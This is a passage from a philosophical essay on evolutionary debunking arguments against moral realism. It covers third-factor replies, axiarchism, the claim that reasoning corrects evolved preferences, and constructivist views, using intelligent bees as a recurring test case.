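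Skarsaune seems right here. Realists hold that moral claims are true independently of attitudes towards those claims, and a person who dislikes her toothache has an attitude towards the toothache, not towards a moral claim. As Berker points out, nearly all naturalists base normative facts on states like desire, pleasure and pain. If relying on such states made someone an anti-realist, almost no naturalists would be realists for Street to argue against.

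### Whether these replies are circular

All of these arguments begin with a moral claim that seems obvious to humans. Street objects that evolution also explains why the claim seems obvious. She compares the realist to someone who believes she has won a lottery only because she entered it. When asked why she thinks her values are among the few correct ones, the realist can only repeat some of them, such as that survival is good.

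Other critics call this *bootstrapping*. Suppose a driver who wants to know whether her fuel gauge works sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After a month of this, she decides that the gauge is very reliable. She has learned nothing, because she would have reached the same verdict with a broken gauge. According to these critics, a realist makes the same mistake when she uses her evolved moral beliefs to show that evolution gave her true moral beliefs. Korman and Locke include the charge in a list of drawbacks in *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism*, writing that third-factor theorists "seem to unabashedly beg the question".

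In their 2020 paper, though, Korman and Locke conclude that the charge fails, because every way of making it precise would condemn far too many other beliefs. If we could never rely on a belief that an opponent disputes, meeting one person who doubts everything would leave us with no justified beliefs. If we had to confirm that a source of beliefs is reliable before trusting it, we could never begin, because we would first have to confirm whatever we used to check it. And if we could never argue from some beliefs to a favourable conclusion about those same beliefs, we couldn't defend our senses either, since even an optician testing our eyesight has to rely on sight. On this view, we may trust perception, memory and moral judgement unless we learn something that counts against them.

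Berker agrees that the problem is general. Nobody knows how to justify relying on our most basic faculties without relying on them, and he calls this one of the most difficult problems in philosophy. He separates it from Street's evolutionary argument, which he thinks realists can answer fairly easily. In his view, facts about evolution add little to the general problem, and giving up realism doesn't solve it, since Street's constructivism faces it too.

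Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, presents the debunker with a dilemma. If we may rely on some obvious evaluative truths, realists may use them to explain the match and to correct some of evolution's bad influence. If we may not rely on any, we have no idea what the moral truth is like, so we can't tell that evolution has led us away from it. The second possibility should not comfort a realist much. In Street's analogy of a boat drifting towards Bermuda, a sailor who has no idea where Bermuda is can't tell that the tide has carried her away from it, but she also has no reason to think she has arrived.

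Skarsaune tries to avoid the charge by not assuming that pleasure is good. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, he argues, then evolution has not led us hopelessly astray. If they aren't, then many of our beliefs are false whatever metaethical view we hold, including the belief that it is better to have root-canal surgery with an anaesthetic than without one. Everyone should accept this second conditional, not only realists. The strategy defends realism well, because it shows that realists need not accept anything absurd in either case. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether human preferences match the correct values, because it doesn't establish which case holds.

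Korman and Locke have another objection, which they think does defeat third-factor replies. We may trust our moral beliefs by default, but we can lose this entitlement by learning where the beliefs came from. Suppose you have been asking a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers, who has a crush on you. When you realise that nobody's feelings influence the answers, you should give up the beliefs you formed. Korman and Locke think this is because the facts played no part in explaining your beliefs. In their view, this lack of explanation matters in itself, and not only as a sign that the beliefs were probably false or lucky. If they are right, a realist who concedes that moral facts don't explain her moral beliefs is no longer entitled to use those beliefs in a third-factor argument.

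Cutter, in *From Moral Realism to Axiarchism*, supports this with a case invented by Dustin Crummett. Goblins are so mischievous that they can't cooperate without believing that someone will judge them after death. So they evolved a powerful intuition that there is a being, the Judge, who exists necessarily but did not create the world and does nothing in it until they die. The goblins know how they came to have this intuition. Given what they believe, they could not easily have been mistaken, since evolution was bound to give them the belief and the Judge was bound to exist. Yet it seems irrational for them to keep believing in him.

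A third-factor theorist can answer that feeding children is good because it keeps them alive, whereas the goblins' mischief doesn't make it true that the Judge exists.

This answer defends beliefs that rest on the goodness of survival, but not the belief that survival is good, because nothing further makes survival good in the way that survival makes feeding good. Cutter likewise says that a third factor can explain why we are right about less basic moral truths, such as that eating is good, but that no third factor explains why we are right about the most basic ones. This still helps the realist, who is left with one or two beliefs that look like lucky guesses instead of hundreds.

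### What an intelligent bee could argue

One of Darwin's imagined sisters, who think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, could defend her conscience in the same way:

1. Killing surplus brothers saves food and keeps the hive alive.
2. Through natural selection, this fact helped to cause our belief that we have a duty to kill them.
3. The survival of the hive matters more than anything else, so we have a duty to kill them in virtue of the same fact.
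4. So our belief is true, and it is no accident that it is true.

Her argument has the same form as the human one, and its biology may be just as good. We would reject step 3, but it would seem as obvious to her as the goodness of survival seems to us. If we objected that she was assuming what she needed to prove, she could reply that any defence of a basic faculty must use that faculty.

Human premises would support her moral beliefs less well. Enoch's premise implies that something counts in favour of killing her brothers, because it helps the hive to survive, but that their deaths count against it. It doesn't give her a sacred duty to kill them. Wielenberg's implies that brothers intelligent enough to believe that they have rights do have them, if anyone does, so a brother who protested would be correct. Skarsaune's premise is more favourable to her. If she enjoys the killing, it is good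 for her in one way, and the pain is bad for her brothers, but neither fact settles whether she should do it. Cutter thinks that fratricide would be wrong even for intelligent bees, since creatures capable of moral judgement are presumably persons.

Both humans and the bee have a third-factor argument, so having one doesn't help someone undecided between the two species to choose. Each argument explains why a match would be no accident *if* its moral premise is true. A third-factor reply therefore answers the objection that a match would need a miracle, but it gives an undecided person no new reason to believe that human preferences match the moral truth. The bee's argument doesn't show that the human premises are false, either.

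The proposed third factors also can't explain why primates in particular would match the moral truth, and this limitation matters more for the internalist version of the coincidence argument. Natural selection, pain and the capacity to reason aren't peculiar to primates. Bees and lobsters that became intelligent would presumably have all three, so Enoch's, Wielenberg's and Skarsaune's premises would vindicate much the same core of values in every species. At most, the third factors show that the species start closer to each other and to the truth than their most striking disagreements suggest.

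In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson replies to Street's criticism of naturalists who think moral facts are natural facts that inquiry can uncover. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) supposes that Williamson is right and that we know many mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, but argues that this knowledge would not settle what to do. A bee might concede that humans have the facts about "ought" right and still wonder whether to spare her brother. An internalist moral realist will say that a rational bee who grasped those facts would feel moved to spare him. But the bee could feel moved to spare him without having settled whether to do it, so the realist would have to claim more than internalism guarantees to answer Clarke-Doane.

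### A world ordered towards value

Korman and Locke conclude that realists need an account on which moral facts help to explain our moral beliefs. Cutter offers one, at the price of a much larger claim about the universe. *Axiarchism*, as he uses the word, is the view that goodness explains why there is a natural world at all and why it has some of its most general features. Its rival is *metaphysical naturalism*, on which nothing concrete exists beyond the natural world and nature has no fundamental purpose. (This differs from naturalism about ethics. A metaphysical naturalist can think that moral facts are non-natural.) His argument runs roughly as follows:

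1. There are moral truths independent of our attitudes, and our moral beliefs are largely correct.
2. If metaphysical naturalism is true, it is a major coincidence that they are correct, and moral truths play no part in explaining them.
3. We should avoid accepting either of these results if we reasonably can.
4. Some forms of axiarchism avoid both.
5. So moral realists have some reason to prefer axiarchism to metaphysical naturalism.

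Cutter starts from moral realism because he finds it close to undeniable. He thinks the wrongness of torturing cats for fun is about as obvious as anything, and that it is only slightly less obvious that such torture would still be wrong if a whole society approved of it after full reflection. He doesn't expect to persuade people who are as sure of metaphysical naturalism as they are that torturing cats is wrong. His argument is for people who consider naturalism no more than a respectable guess.

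Not every axiarchist believes in God. John Leslie and Parfit suggested that it might be a basic truth, with no further explanation, that things are a certain way because it is good for them to be so. Nagel suggested that nature has laws that direct it towards valuable outcomes. Cutter thinks that a universe aimed at goodness suits a basic theory of the world better than one aimed at, say, spaghetti, because goodness seems simpler and less arbitrary. He also thinks that axiarchism could explain several other facts at once, such as the existence of consciousness, the elegance of the laws of nature, and physical constants within the narrow range that permits life.

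Theists offer the most detailed explanation. God would know the moral truths and, being perfectly good, would probably want some creatures to know them too, because it is valuable for agents to form correct moral beliefs and live by them. He could have intervened at important points in evolution to produce reliable consciences, or chosen laws and starting conditions that led to them without intervention. Either way, we would have got our moral beliefs through evolution, and a match with the moral truth would not be a coincidence.

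The moral truths would also help to explain our beliefs, by way of God's. Suppose we ought to keep our promises. God perceives this truth and so designs us to find it intuitive, and we believe it because we find it intuitive. Axiarchists who don't believe in God have more trouble showing that moral truths explain our beliefs, unless they suppose that something like a mind lies at the foundation of nature or that we perceive basic moral truths directly.

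Cutter's other proposal is that some of our innate moral reactions are themselves God's commands. He doesn't think all morality comes from commands, since torturing innocent people would be wrong even without them. But we may have a duty to obey a legitimate authority, and God could issue commands by building certain reactions into us. This would explain how an act that everyone finds repugnant, such as secret and harmless incest between consenting adults, could be wrong even though nobody can say why.

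The sisters in Darwin's example could use this proposal too, because they might take their urge to kill their brothers as a command written on their hearts. Cutter can answer that God commands only some of what creatures feel they must do, and that killing a person is wrong independently of commands. But that answer relies on human moral beliefs, so the bee can accuse him of circularity just as Street accuses Enoch. The theistic explanation also depends on the moral claim that it is valuable for creatures to have correct moral beliefs. If it weren't, a perfectly good God might have no reason to provide them.

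Axiarchism does have an advantage over third factors. If the world is ordered so that creatures capable of moral thought will understand morality, then any species that becomes capable of it will probably start fairly close to the correct values. Darwin's sisters would be conceivable but unlikely ever to evolve. Primates wouldn't need to be special, because the same would have been true of bees if they had become capable of moral thought instead. An axiarchist can therefore deny that evolution would have started intelligent species with very different basic preferences, which is a premise the internalist version of the coincidence argument needs.

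Even if God guided evolution, the match may not be close. Cutter himself doubts that humans have especially good moral instincts. He cites Peter van Inwagen's view that typical human beings see nothing wrong with genocide, and that most people have assumed that a tribe will kill or enslave those whose land it takes. Cutter suggests that God could also guide cultural change, and mentions the claim that Christianity spread ideas such as universal human rights. If so, guided evolution still left our ancestors badly wrong about one of the most important moral questions for a very long time.

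### Suffering and waste in evolution

The suffering and death in nature are harder to reconcile with the idea that the world is ordered towards the good. In 1860 Darwin wrote to the botanist Asa Gray that he could not persuade himself that a kind and all-powerful God would have deliberately created wasps whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. Natural selection depends on animals producing more young than can survive, so in many species most young die early, of hunger, disease or predation. The great majority of species that have ever lived are extinct. An all-powerful God who wanted creatures with reliable consciences could apparently have made them without any of this.

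Theists often say that God allows evil because morally responsible agents are worth the harm they may do. This does little to explain why the caterpillars suffered, if they can suffer, long before any such agents existed. Theists can also say that God has reasons we can't see. But then he might equally have such reasons for letting us hold false moral beliefs, and we could no longer be confident that he gave us reliable consciences.

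Axiarchists who don't believe in God can reply more easily, because they posit no all-powerful agent who could have prevented the suffering. They may think that nature has only a limited tendency towards the good. Cutter's definition allows this, since it concerns only certain basic and general features of the world. But a weaker tendency also gives us less reason to expect evolved consciences to be reliable, since an order that permits parasitic wasps might also permit consciences like those of Darwin's sisters.

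The weight this objection deserves depends partly on how convincing one finds the other evidence for such an order, including the life-permitting constants. The objection also relies on the moral belief that animal suffering is bad. A debunker who thinks we should suspend all our moral beliefs can't say that the world looks badly ordered, because she has no view of what a well-ordered world would look like. But Cutter hopes to persuade moral realists who trust their own judgement about cruelty to cats, and they can raise the objection.

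## The reply that reasoning corrects evolved preferences

A realist who rejects axiarchism can still hold that people find moral truths by reasoning. Natural selection gave our ancestors a general ability to reason because it helped them find food, plan hunts and spot cheats. We can use the same ability on questions that never affected anyone's survival, as we do when we study distant galaxies, and some of those questions may be moral. Moral reasoning would then be a by-product of selection for something else, as reading is, and people could use it to discover moral truths that selection never favoured and to correct preferences that it did.

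Parfit's discussion of time and pain shows how such a correction might go. Most people would rather have had ten hours of pain yesterday than face one hour of it tomorrow. As Kahane (2011) explains in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Parfit thought this preference irrational and saw that it has an obvious evolutionary explanation, but he didn't use the explanation to show that it was irrational. We would all have the preference whether or not it was justified, so its popularity is no evidence that it is. To find out, we have to think about pain and time. Michael Huemer, another realist, gives biology a larger role. He thinks that evolution may have left us with moral biases, and that sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour, can help us identify and correct for them.

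William FitzPatrick has defended this reply at length. *Debunking evolutionary debunking of ethical realism* (FitzPatrick 2015) answers both debunkers who argue from the origin of our moral capacities and those who argue from the origin of our moral beliefs. In *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017), he grants that selection did not tune our moral capacities to the truth the way it tuned our eyesight to nearby objects. He argues that this shows only that we can't expect *selection* to have made them reliable. People may still have made them more reliable by training them through generations of moral argument and experience. They could then override some evolved reactions and keep others, such as the disposition to care for their children, because they have independently judged those to be right.

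FitzPatrick's case rests on a distinction between two ways of coming to believe something. One has nothing to do with whether the belief is true, as with the answers of the magic 8-ball. Richard Joyce, a debunker, gives the example of a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. FitzPatrick contrasts this with someone who believes that there are infinitely many primes because she has followed Euclid's proof. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one. The result's prime factors are therefore not on the list, so no finite list contains every prime. We can't properly explain why she believes the theorem without mentioning that she saw why it is true.

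Some moral beliefs may be like hers. FitzPatrick's example is the belief that the Taliban did wrong in trying to murder Malala Yousafzai for demanding that girls be able to go to school. People can give reasons for this belief, such as that the attack was cruel and that being a girl is no ground for losing an education. If there are moral truths, perhaps people hold the belief because they have recognised what made the attack wrong. A debunker may answer that people react emotionally first and find reasons afterwards, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as post hoc rationalisation. FitzPatrick agrees that we sometimes deceive ourselves like this. But to debunk morality as a whole, the debunker has to show that people never hold moral beliefs because they recognise good reasons for them, and FitzPatrick doesn't think biology can show that.

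He offers this as a defence of realism, not a proof. He points out that a possible debunking story may well be false. But it is equally possible that we never recognise a moral reason at all. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, argues that realists who deny that evolution explains the content of our moral judgements still face an empirical challenge. So the realist needs some evidence that reasoning can take us from what selection favoured to moral facts that had nothing to do with selection.

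### The comparison with mathematics

Mathematics looks like such evidence. Selection may have favoured our ancestors for telling two lions from three, but it did not favour them for understanding ten-dimensional geometry, which people now understand. FitzPatrick also mentions quantum physics and philosophy, and notes that debunkers themselves rely on philosophical reasoning that selection did not design for that purpose.

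A debunker can reply that mathematicians extend a kind of reasoning that selection did make accurate, whereas moral thinkers have nothing accurate to extend. FitzPatrick answers that our ancestors also had to be good at evaluation, such as judging which shelters and hunting partners were good, and which mushrooms they ought to leave alone if they wanted to stay alive. These examples support his case less than he suggests. The judgement about the mushrooms is correct because the mushrooms are poisonous and the person wants to live. Selection would favour accuracy about how to achieve one's aims, but not about which aims are worth having, and humans and bees differ over the second question.

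Joyce has a different reason for treating mathematics as special. He accepts that his argument would be flawed if it also showed that we aren't justified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2. He thinks it doesn't show this, because we can't explain how that belief helped anyone without assuming that it is true. If two animals are behind a bush with one lion to the left and one to the right, the animal that believes that 1 + 1 = 2 stays where it is, while the one that believes that 1 + 1 = 0 walks out and the lions eat it.

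Clarke-Doane (2012), in *Morality and Mathematics*, doubts that the two subjects differ in the way debunkers need, and argues that the evolutionary challenge is equally a challenge for realists about mathematics. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, explains why by looking more closely at the lions. Taken at face value, "1 + 1 = 2" is about numbers, which are abstract objects. What mattered to the animals was a fact about lions: if there is exactly one on the left and exactly one on the right, and no lion is in both places, then there are exactly two. Logicians can state this without mentioning numbers at all. If *Lx* means "x is a lion on the left", then "there is exactly one lion on the left" becomes

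∃x (*Lx* ∧ ∀y (*Ly* → y = x))

"Exactly one lion is on the left" means that something is a lion on the left, and anything that is a lion on the left is that same thing. We can write out "exactly two" in a similar way. The explanation of why the cautious animal survived therefore requires logic and facts about lions, but no truths about numbers. If moral beliefs lose their support because moral truths had no role in producing them, our beliefs about numbers seem to lose theirs as well.

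Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong object that a truth about lions explains only why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped with lions. The belief would have helped with cliffs and berries too, and we want to explain that general fact. Clarke-Doane suggests using a stronger logic, which makes claims about all properties at once, but he admits that many philosophers find our knowledge of that logic as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic. He mentions other options but doesn't settle on one.

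If the parallel holds, it helps realists answer debunkers who trust mathematics, as nearly everyone does. But it also makes mathematics less useful as a precedent. Realists cite mathematics as a clear case of reasoning that reaches independent facts, and Clarke-Doane's argument implies that we don't understand how reasoning does this in mathematics either.

Clarke-Doane also thinks the parallel fails in another way. One of Euclid's axioms implies that exactly one line through a given point runs parallel to a given line. This doesn't hold in other geometries, and as pure mathematics none of these geometries is mistaken. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, argues that many mathematical questions are like this, because mathematical reality is rich enough to make different answers true, but that a question about what to do needs a single answer. Human and bee mathematicians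 who chose different axioms could both be right, but this can't resolve a disagreement between a human and a bee about whether the bee should kill her brother. Clarke-Doane concludes that we can explain this kind of objectivity only by giving up realism about practical questions, so although a realist can use his argument against debunkers, he doesn't share the realist's view.

### Debunking partiality but not benevolence

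de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use the by-product account to defend a particular moral theory. They begin with a problem that troubled the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He found two principles rational. *Rational egoism* tells each person to promote only her own good. *Universal benevolence* tells each person to give anyone else's good as much weight as her own, except where it is a smaller good or she is less certain of knowing or achieving it. The two often conflict, and Sidgwick could not show that reason favours either. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution can break the tie, in roughly these steps:

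1. We should not rely on an intuition if we can plausibly explain it as the result of evolution or another process that doesn't track the truth.
2. We can explain the intuition that we may favour ourselves and our kin in this way, since animals that did so left more descendants.
3. We can't explain belief in universal benevolence in this way. People who acted on it would have spent time and food on other people's children, and would have left fewer of their own.
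4. A better explanation is that selection made us reasoners because reasoning solved practical problems, and creatures that can reason may be bound to discover some truths that don't help them survive.
5. So evolution undermines egoism and partiality to kin, and leaves universal benevolence standing.

They count it in favour of universal benevolence that it was useless to our ancestors, because this rules out the usual debunking explanation. Even if every step works, the argument doesn't prove that partiality is wrong, because a debunking argument removes a reason for believing something, and the belief may still be true.

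Critics have attacked both empirical steps. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that giving priority to oneself and one's family is different from caring about nothing else. Selection plausibly favoured giving priority. But complete egoists would have done badly in small, close-knit groups, so selection may even explain why most people find egoism repellent. FitzPatrick questions the third step by inventing a debunking story about benevolence. Our ancestors mostly met members of their own small groups, so a fairly indiscriminate sympathy might have served them well enough, even if some of it was wasted on outsiders. Later cultures could have extended the same sympathy to strangers and then to animals.

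Cofnas (2020) devotes a chapter of his doctoral thesis to a possible debunking explanation of the principle. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that evolution debunks either both egoism and utilitarianism or neither. None of these explanations has much evidence behind it, but if a merely plausible one is enough to make partiality suspect, then benevolence is suspect too.

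### Kahane's objections

Kahane thinks debunking arguments are hard to limit to their intended targets. His 2011 paper takes up an example from the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene. If distant children leave us unmoved only because our ancestors could never interact with distant people, Greene finds it uncomfortable to conclude that ignoring those children is fine. Kahane replies that an egoist could use the same reasoning to dismiss our concern for nearby children, which is also an accident of evolution. The egoist's concern for himself is open to the same argument, since selection favoured animals that cared about their own pain and death. Anyone who starts debunking preferences by their origins may end up with no reason to care about anything.

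In the 2014 paper, Kahane grants de Lazari-Radek and Singer their claims about what evolution explains, but argues that their argument still fails. Universal benevolence requires us to weigh everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good is, as its defenders admit. They need a theory of welfare, and presumably one on which suffering is bad. But the belief that pain is bad is about the easiest evaluative belief to explain by natural selection. Street remarks that a creature that relished the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants. By the standard in step 1, then, we should not rely on our belief that pain is bad, and without it universal benevolence would give us nothing to aim at.

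De Lazari-Radek and Singer can hardly reply that this belief has a different origin from partiality. As Kahane points out, a tendency to put one's own good first changes behaviour only in someone who has some idea of what her good is. So if selection gave us partiality, it must also have given us core beliefs about pain and death. De Lazari-Radek and Singer instead reply that if evolution threatens every theory of welfare, no theory gains an advantage and we can go on comparing them on other grounds. Kahane compares them to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great. Once the members discover that he brainwashed them all, they shouldn't go back to that argument.

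A few views of welfare might survive because selection would not obviously have favoured them, such as the belief that the good life consists of celibate communion with God or ascetic contemplation of deep truths. If we combined one of these views with universal benevolence, it would follow that we should spread contemplation as widely as possible and that agony is not bad. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would surely reject this, but Kahane thinks they could do so only by insisting on the intuition that suffering is bad, and Singer has criticised that kind of appeal to intuition throughout his career.

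Kahane considers several ways to rescue the belief that pain is bad and argues that each would rescue partiality too. If reason independently confirms that pain is bad, as Parfit seems to say, a parent can say that reason also confirms her special duty to her child. A third-factor explanation has to start from a deep evaluative conviction, and the parent has deep convictions of her own. Giving up realism would remove the evolutionary threat to the belief about pain, but it would also remove the threat to the belief in partiality.

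Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends de Lazari-Radek and Singer by denying that evolution debunks the belief that pain is bad. Selection favoured animals that avoided injury, but an animal that already hates pain gains little by also *believing* that pain is bad. Bramble also thinks that the hatred may be older than the link between pain and injury. Perhaps the earliest animals hated pain, but injury did not cause them any. A mutation that made injury painful would then have kept its bearers away from danger, and selection would have spread it. In that case, selection would not have produced the hatred itself. A realist could then suggest that the animals hated pain because it really is bad, and that this is obvious enough for even a simple creature to notice.

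Bramble admits that painful injury and the hatred of pain could instead have evolved together, in which case the debunking explanation would succeed. He rejects this possibility because any feeling could have served as the thing to avoid, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. This argument relies heavily on how pain seems to creatures who have evolved to avoid it. He also assumes much more than the by-product account did. De Lazari-Radek and Singer proposed that reasoners discovered moral truths late, as a side effect, while Bramble's realist holds that the badness of pain influenced animals long before any of them could reason.

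Kahane's objections do more damage to selective debunking than to the general idea that reasoning finds moral truths. Crisp (2025) still finds egoistic reasons more vulnerable than utilitarian ones, partly because of doubts about personal identity. FitzPatrick recommends that realists give up selective debunking. Knowing that evolution favoured a preference would then not tell them whether to correct it, and they would have to argue about each preference on its moral merits.

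### Whether reasoning adds anything new

Street doubts that reasoning can free our values from evolution's influence, because we test our evolved values only against other evolved values. FitzPatrick calls this the garbage-in, garbage-out objection. If we begin with false beliefs, making them more consistent will not make them true.

Kahane illustrates the problem with a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A friend tells him that there is nothing special about his backyard, and that if he should count any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. The friend is right that the man is being inconsistent. But if counting grass is pointless, the man gets no closer to the truth by counting more of it. In the same way, if selection alone explains why we care about our families, extending this care to everyone doesn't make it any better supported.

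The argument from partiality to benevolence has the same gap. Suppose a woman thinks that her child's hunger is a reason to feed him and that a stranger's child's hunger is not, and she can find no relevant difference between the children. She could become consistent by caring about both, by caring about neither, or by deciding that being *her* child is the relevant difference. All three positions are consistent, so she can't choose among them by logic alone. To reach universal benevolence she has to judge that hunger matters and that whose child is hungry does not, and Street will ask where those judgements came from.

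A realist can answer that the woman recognises these things, as someone who follows Euclid's proof recognises that any finite list of primes is incomplete. According to FitzPatrick, debunkers have to claim that *only* selection and other causes that don't track moral truth have shaped our moral thinking. Biologists have not established that, and a realist has no reason to grant it. FitzPatrick is right that a debunker who wants to refute realism has to defend this claim. But natural scientists could correct their own crude evolved ideas with observations, whose accuracy selection favoured to some extent. Moral reasoners have nothing comparable, unless Bramble is right that the experience of pain reveals that it is bad. The realist has explained how reasoning *could* add something new, but someone undecided about realism would still want an example that Street could not explain away.

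### What the reply concedes

If reasoning does lead to the moral truth, our reflective preferences are more likely to match the correct values, but our present preferences are only slightly more likely to. A third-factor theorist thinks that selection pushed our present preferences in roughly the right direction. On the by-product account, selection pushed them towards whatever left more descendants, and reasoning has to correct the result. Kahane calls it a lucky coincidence when an evolved preference turns out to be right anyway. People who give this reply therefore accept much of the argument that our starting preferences would match the correct values only by luck.

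If the correct values give a stranger's child the same weight as one's own, the mismatch with human preferences is large. A mother might save her own child from a fire even if ten other children died. If all their lives would go equally well, she gives her child's good more than ten times the weight she gives another's, when the correct ratio is one to one. She might read de Lazari-Radek and Singer, find no mistake, and sincerely conclude that she ought to save the ten. If motivational internalism is true, she will then be somewhat motivated to save them. But she will probably still save her own child, because correcting her moral belief has hardly changed what she most wants.

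On the internalist version of the coincidence argument, this mother either hasn't fully grasped the moral truth or isn't fully rational, and most people would do no better on either count.

Universal benevolence would not require parents to treat all children alike in daily life. Sidgwick's principle allows for limits on what a person can know and achieve, and parents usually know their own children's needs best and are well placed to meet them. Impartial parents might still put their own children to bed, but they would spend their money very differently wherever it could do more good for other people's children.

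A realist who accepts FitzPatrick's version of the reply needn't concede so much. FitzPatrick thinks there may be good reasons, apart from evolution, to believe that people have special duties to the children they bring into the world. If so, the mother's preference may be partly or wholly right. Realists who agree that reasoning corrects our preferences can therefore disagree about how much correction those preferences need, since this depends on what the moral truth is.

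### Whether reasoning bees would reach the same principle

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument should apply to intelligent bees as well as to us. Natural selection would explain why a worker bee puts her own hive first, but would not so easily explain a belief that her hive matters no more than a rival's. If bees came to believe this after long argument, and their evolution didn't explain the belief better, that would be some evidence that reasoning can lead very different minds to impartiality.

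Reasoning might not lead bees to our kind of impartiality. They could conclude that every hive matters equally and that a single bee matters only as a part of her hive. Suppose a flood threatens one hive of 50,000 bees and five hives of 2,000 each, and rescuers can save either the large hive or all five small ones. Someone who counts individuals will save the large hive, because the small ones hold only 10,000 bees in total, while someone who counts hives will save the five. Both are impartial, but they disagree about whose good counts, and a rule against favouritism doesn't settle that or what the good consists of. They might at least agree that pain is bad, if Bramble is right that even simple creatures can notice this.

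Suppose, though, that the bees never accepted universal benevolence in any form. A defender of the by-product account would have to say that they had reasoned badly or not for long enough. We could partly test this by seeing whether the bees could prove our theorems and find the errors in our physics. If they could, their general reasoning would be at least as good as ours, and general reasoning is supposed to have led us to the principle. Lasting disagreement with such bees would therefore count heavily against the account. Its defender could add, as FitzPatrick does, that reasoners also need moral training and experience, and argue that the bees had the wrong kind. But human moral training began with human sympathies, and the bees could say the same of ours. We would then need a reason to think that primates had started with the right sympathies, and reasoning was supposed to spare us from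 needing one.

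## The reply that correct values depend on the valuer

Even after long reflection, intelligent bees and humans might disagree about whether a sister should kill her brother. A realist has to say that at least one species is wrong, and needs a reason to think it is the bees. Some philosophers think neither species need be wrong, because correct values depend on the valuer. If they are right, evolution can't have led us away from our correct values, because we had none until evolution gave us something to care about.

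The coincidence argument relies on there being only one set of correct values, which humans and bees can't both be close to if their values are far apart. But if each species has its own correct values, both can match theirs exactly, and primates would need neither luck nor a special talent for morality to do so.

Philosophers who give this reply disagree about whether correct values depend on an individual's attitudes, a society's needs or the values typical of a species.

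### Street's constructivism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* defines constructivism as the view that there are normative truths and that they consist in what agents would agree to under specified conditions. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, instead defines it by what follows from a practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already takes some things to be reasons for acting. She argues that we should not define the view by a procedure such as reaching agreement.

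In *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Guardo quotes a more exact definition from Street (2008), on which a consideration is a reason for someone to act if her judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" her other judgements about reasons. Suppose a man judges that he has reason to treat people from another tribe worse. To test this, he holds his other judgements fixed for the moment, perhaps including the judgement that nobody should suffer for an accident of birth, and corrects any false beliefs, such as a belief that the other tribe feels less pain. If he would then give up the judgement about the other tribe, it was mistaken, however sincerely he made it. But if he would sooner give up the judgement about accidents of birth, he may have a reason to treat the other tribe worse.

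It isn't obvious what it means to "follow from" a standpoint. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, think the status of constructivism has been unclear partly because nobody had clearly explained what words like "ought" mean on the view. They try to supply an account on which claims about what we ought to do are made true by our practical commitments.

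A constructivist can accept everything Street says about evolution. Street writes that "[b]efore life began, nothing was valuable." Selection gave our ancestors certain attitudes, culture and reasoning changed them, and the correct values for us are those that hold up when we test them against the rest of our values. Breaking our bones is bad because of attitudes that evolution gave us, so it is no coincidence that evolution would have led us to think it bad.

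On this view, our reflective preferences match the correct values almost by definition, though our present preferences may not, since most of us have tested very few of our judgements. The view also doesn't guarantee that each person has a single set of correct values. The woman who cared about her own child's hunger but not a stranger's could become consistent in three ways, and on Street's view the correct one depends on which of her other attitudes she would keep. If she would reach different values depending on which attitude she questioned first, there may be no fact about which values are correct for her.

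Street calls her view *Humean*, after David Hume, because she thinks that little follows merely from being a valuer. On her view, what a person should value depends on the attitudes that person starts with. Christine Korsgaard, a *Kantian* constructivist, thinks that acting for reasons commits anyone who does it to certain moral duties. If Korsgaard is right, reasoning bees have those duties too and share some correct values with humans, whereas on Street's view the two species might share none.

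Critics can apply the Darwinian dilemma to constructivism too. If Street relied on her evolved values in deciding what value is, her theory is as suspect as the realist's. Street answers that she did not need to rely on them, because an alien investigator with entirely different values could consider the same arguments, including the dilemma, and arrive at the same theory. This assumes that the alien shares our standards for what counts as a reason to *believe* something. Street admits that this complicates her answer, because she thinks a similar dilemma arises for realism about reasons for belief. Her answer still seems stronger than the objection, because her critics need those standards as much as she does.

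### Moral truth for one kind of creature

Moral truth could depend on human needs and limitations without depending on anyone's beliefs. Van Norden thinks there are facts about value of this kind, and compares values to poisons in *Anthropocentric Realism about Values*. Breathing pure carbon dioxide is poisonous for humans but not for plants. We can't tell from physics alone that anything is poisonous, because the idea of poison makes sense only in relation to living things. Yet it is a fact that some things are poisonous for us, whether or not a given person or culture knows it.

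He finds a similar view in Xunzi, an ancient Confucian philosopher. Xunzi thought Heaven was morally indifferent and that people, left to themselves, would fight over what they wanted. So the sage-kings invented rituals and standards of righteousness, which were artificial but justified, because they let people live in harmony. Xunzi seems to have thought the sage-kings had found the one best set of rituals. Van Norden disagrees, and thinks putting flowers on his parents' grave is just as good as the sacrifices Xunzi describes. Human needs can therefore limit what is correct for us without settling every detail.

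David Copp ties moral truth to societies. According to Copp, in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, the point of morality is to let people in a society get along, cooperate, meet their needs and live flourishing lives. Some moral codes would serve this purpose better than others. His theory, roughly, has two steps:

1. A moral code is justified for a society if and only if the society would be rational to choose it over any other code as its shared moral code.
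2. A moral claim is true if it expresses what the justified code implies. If the justified code prohibits theft, then it is true that theft is wrong.

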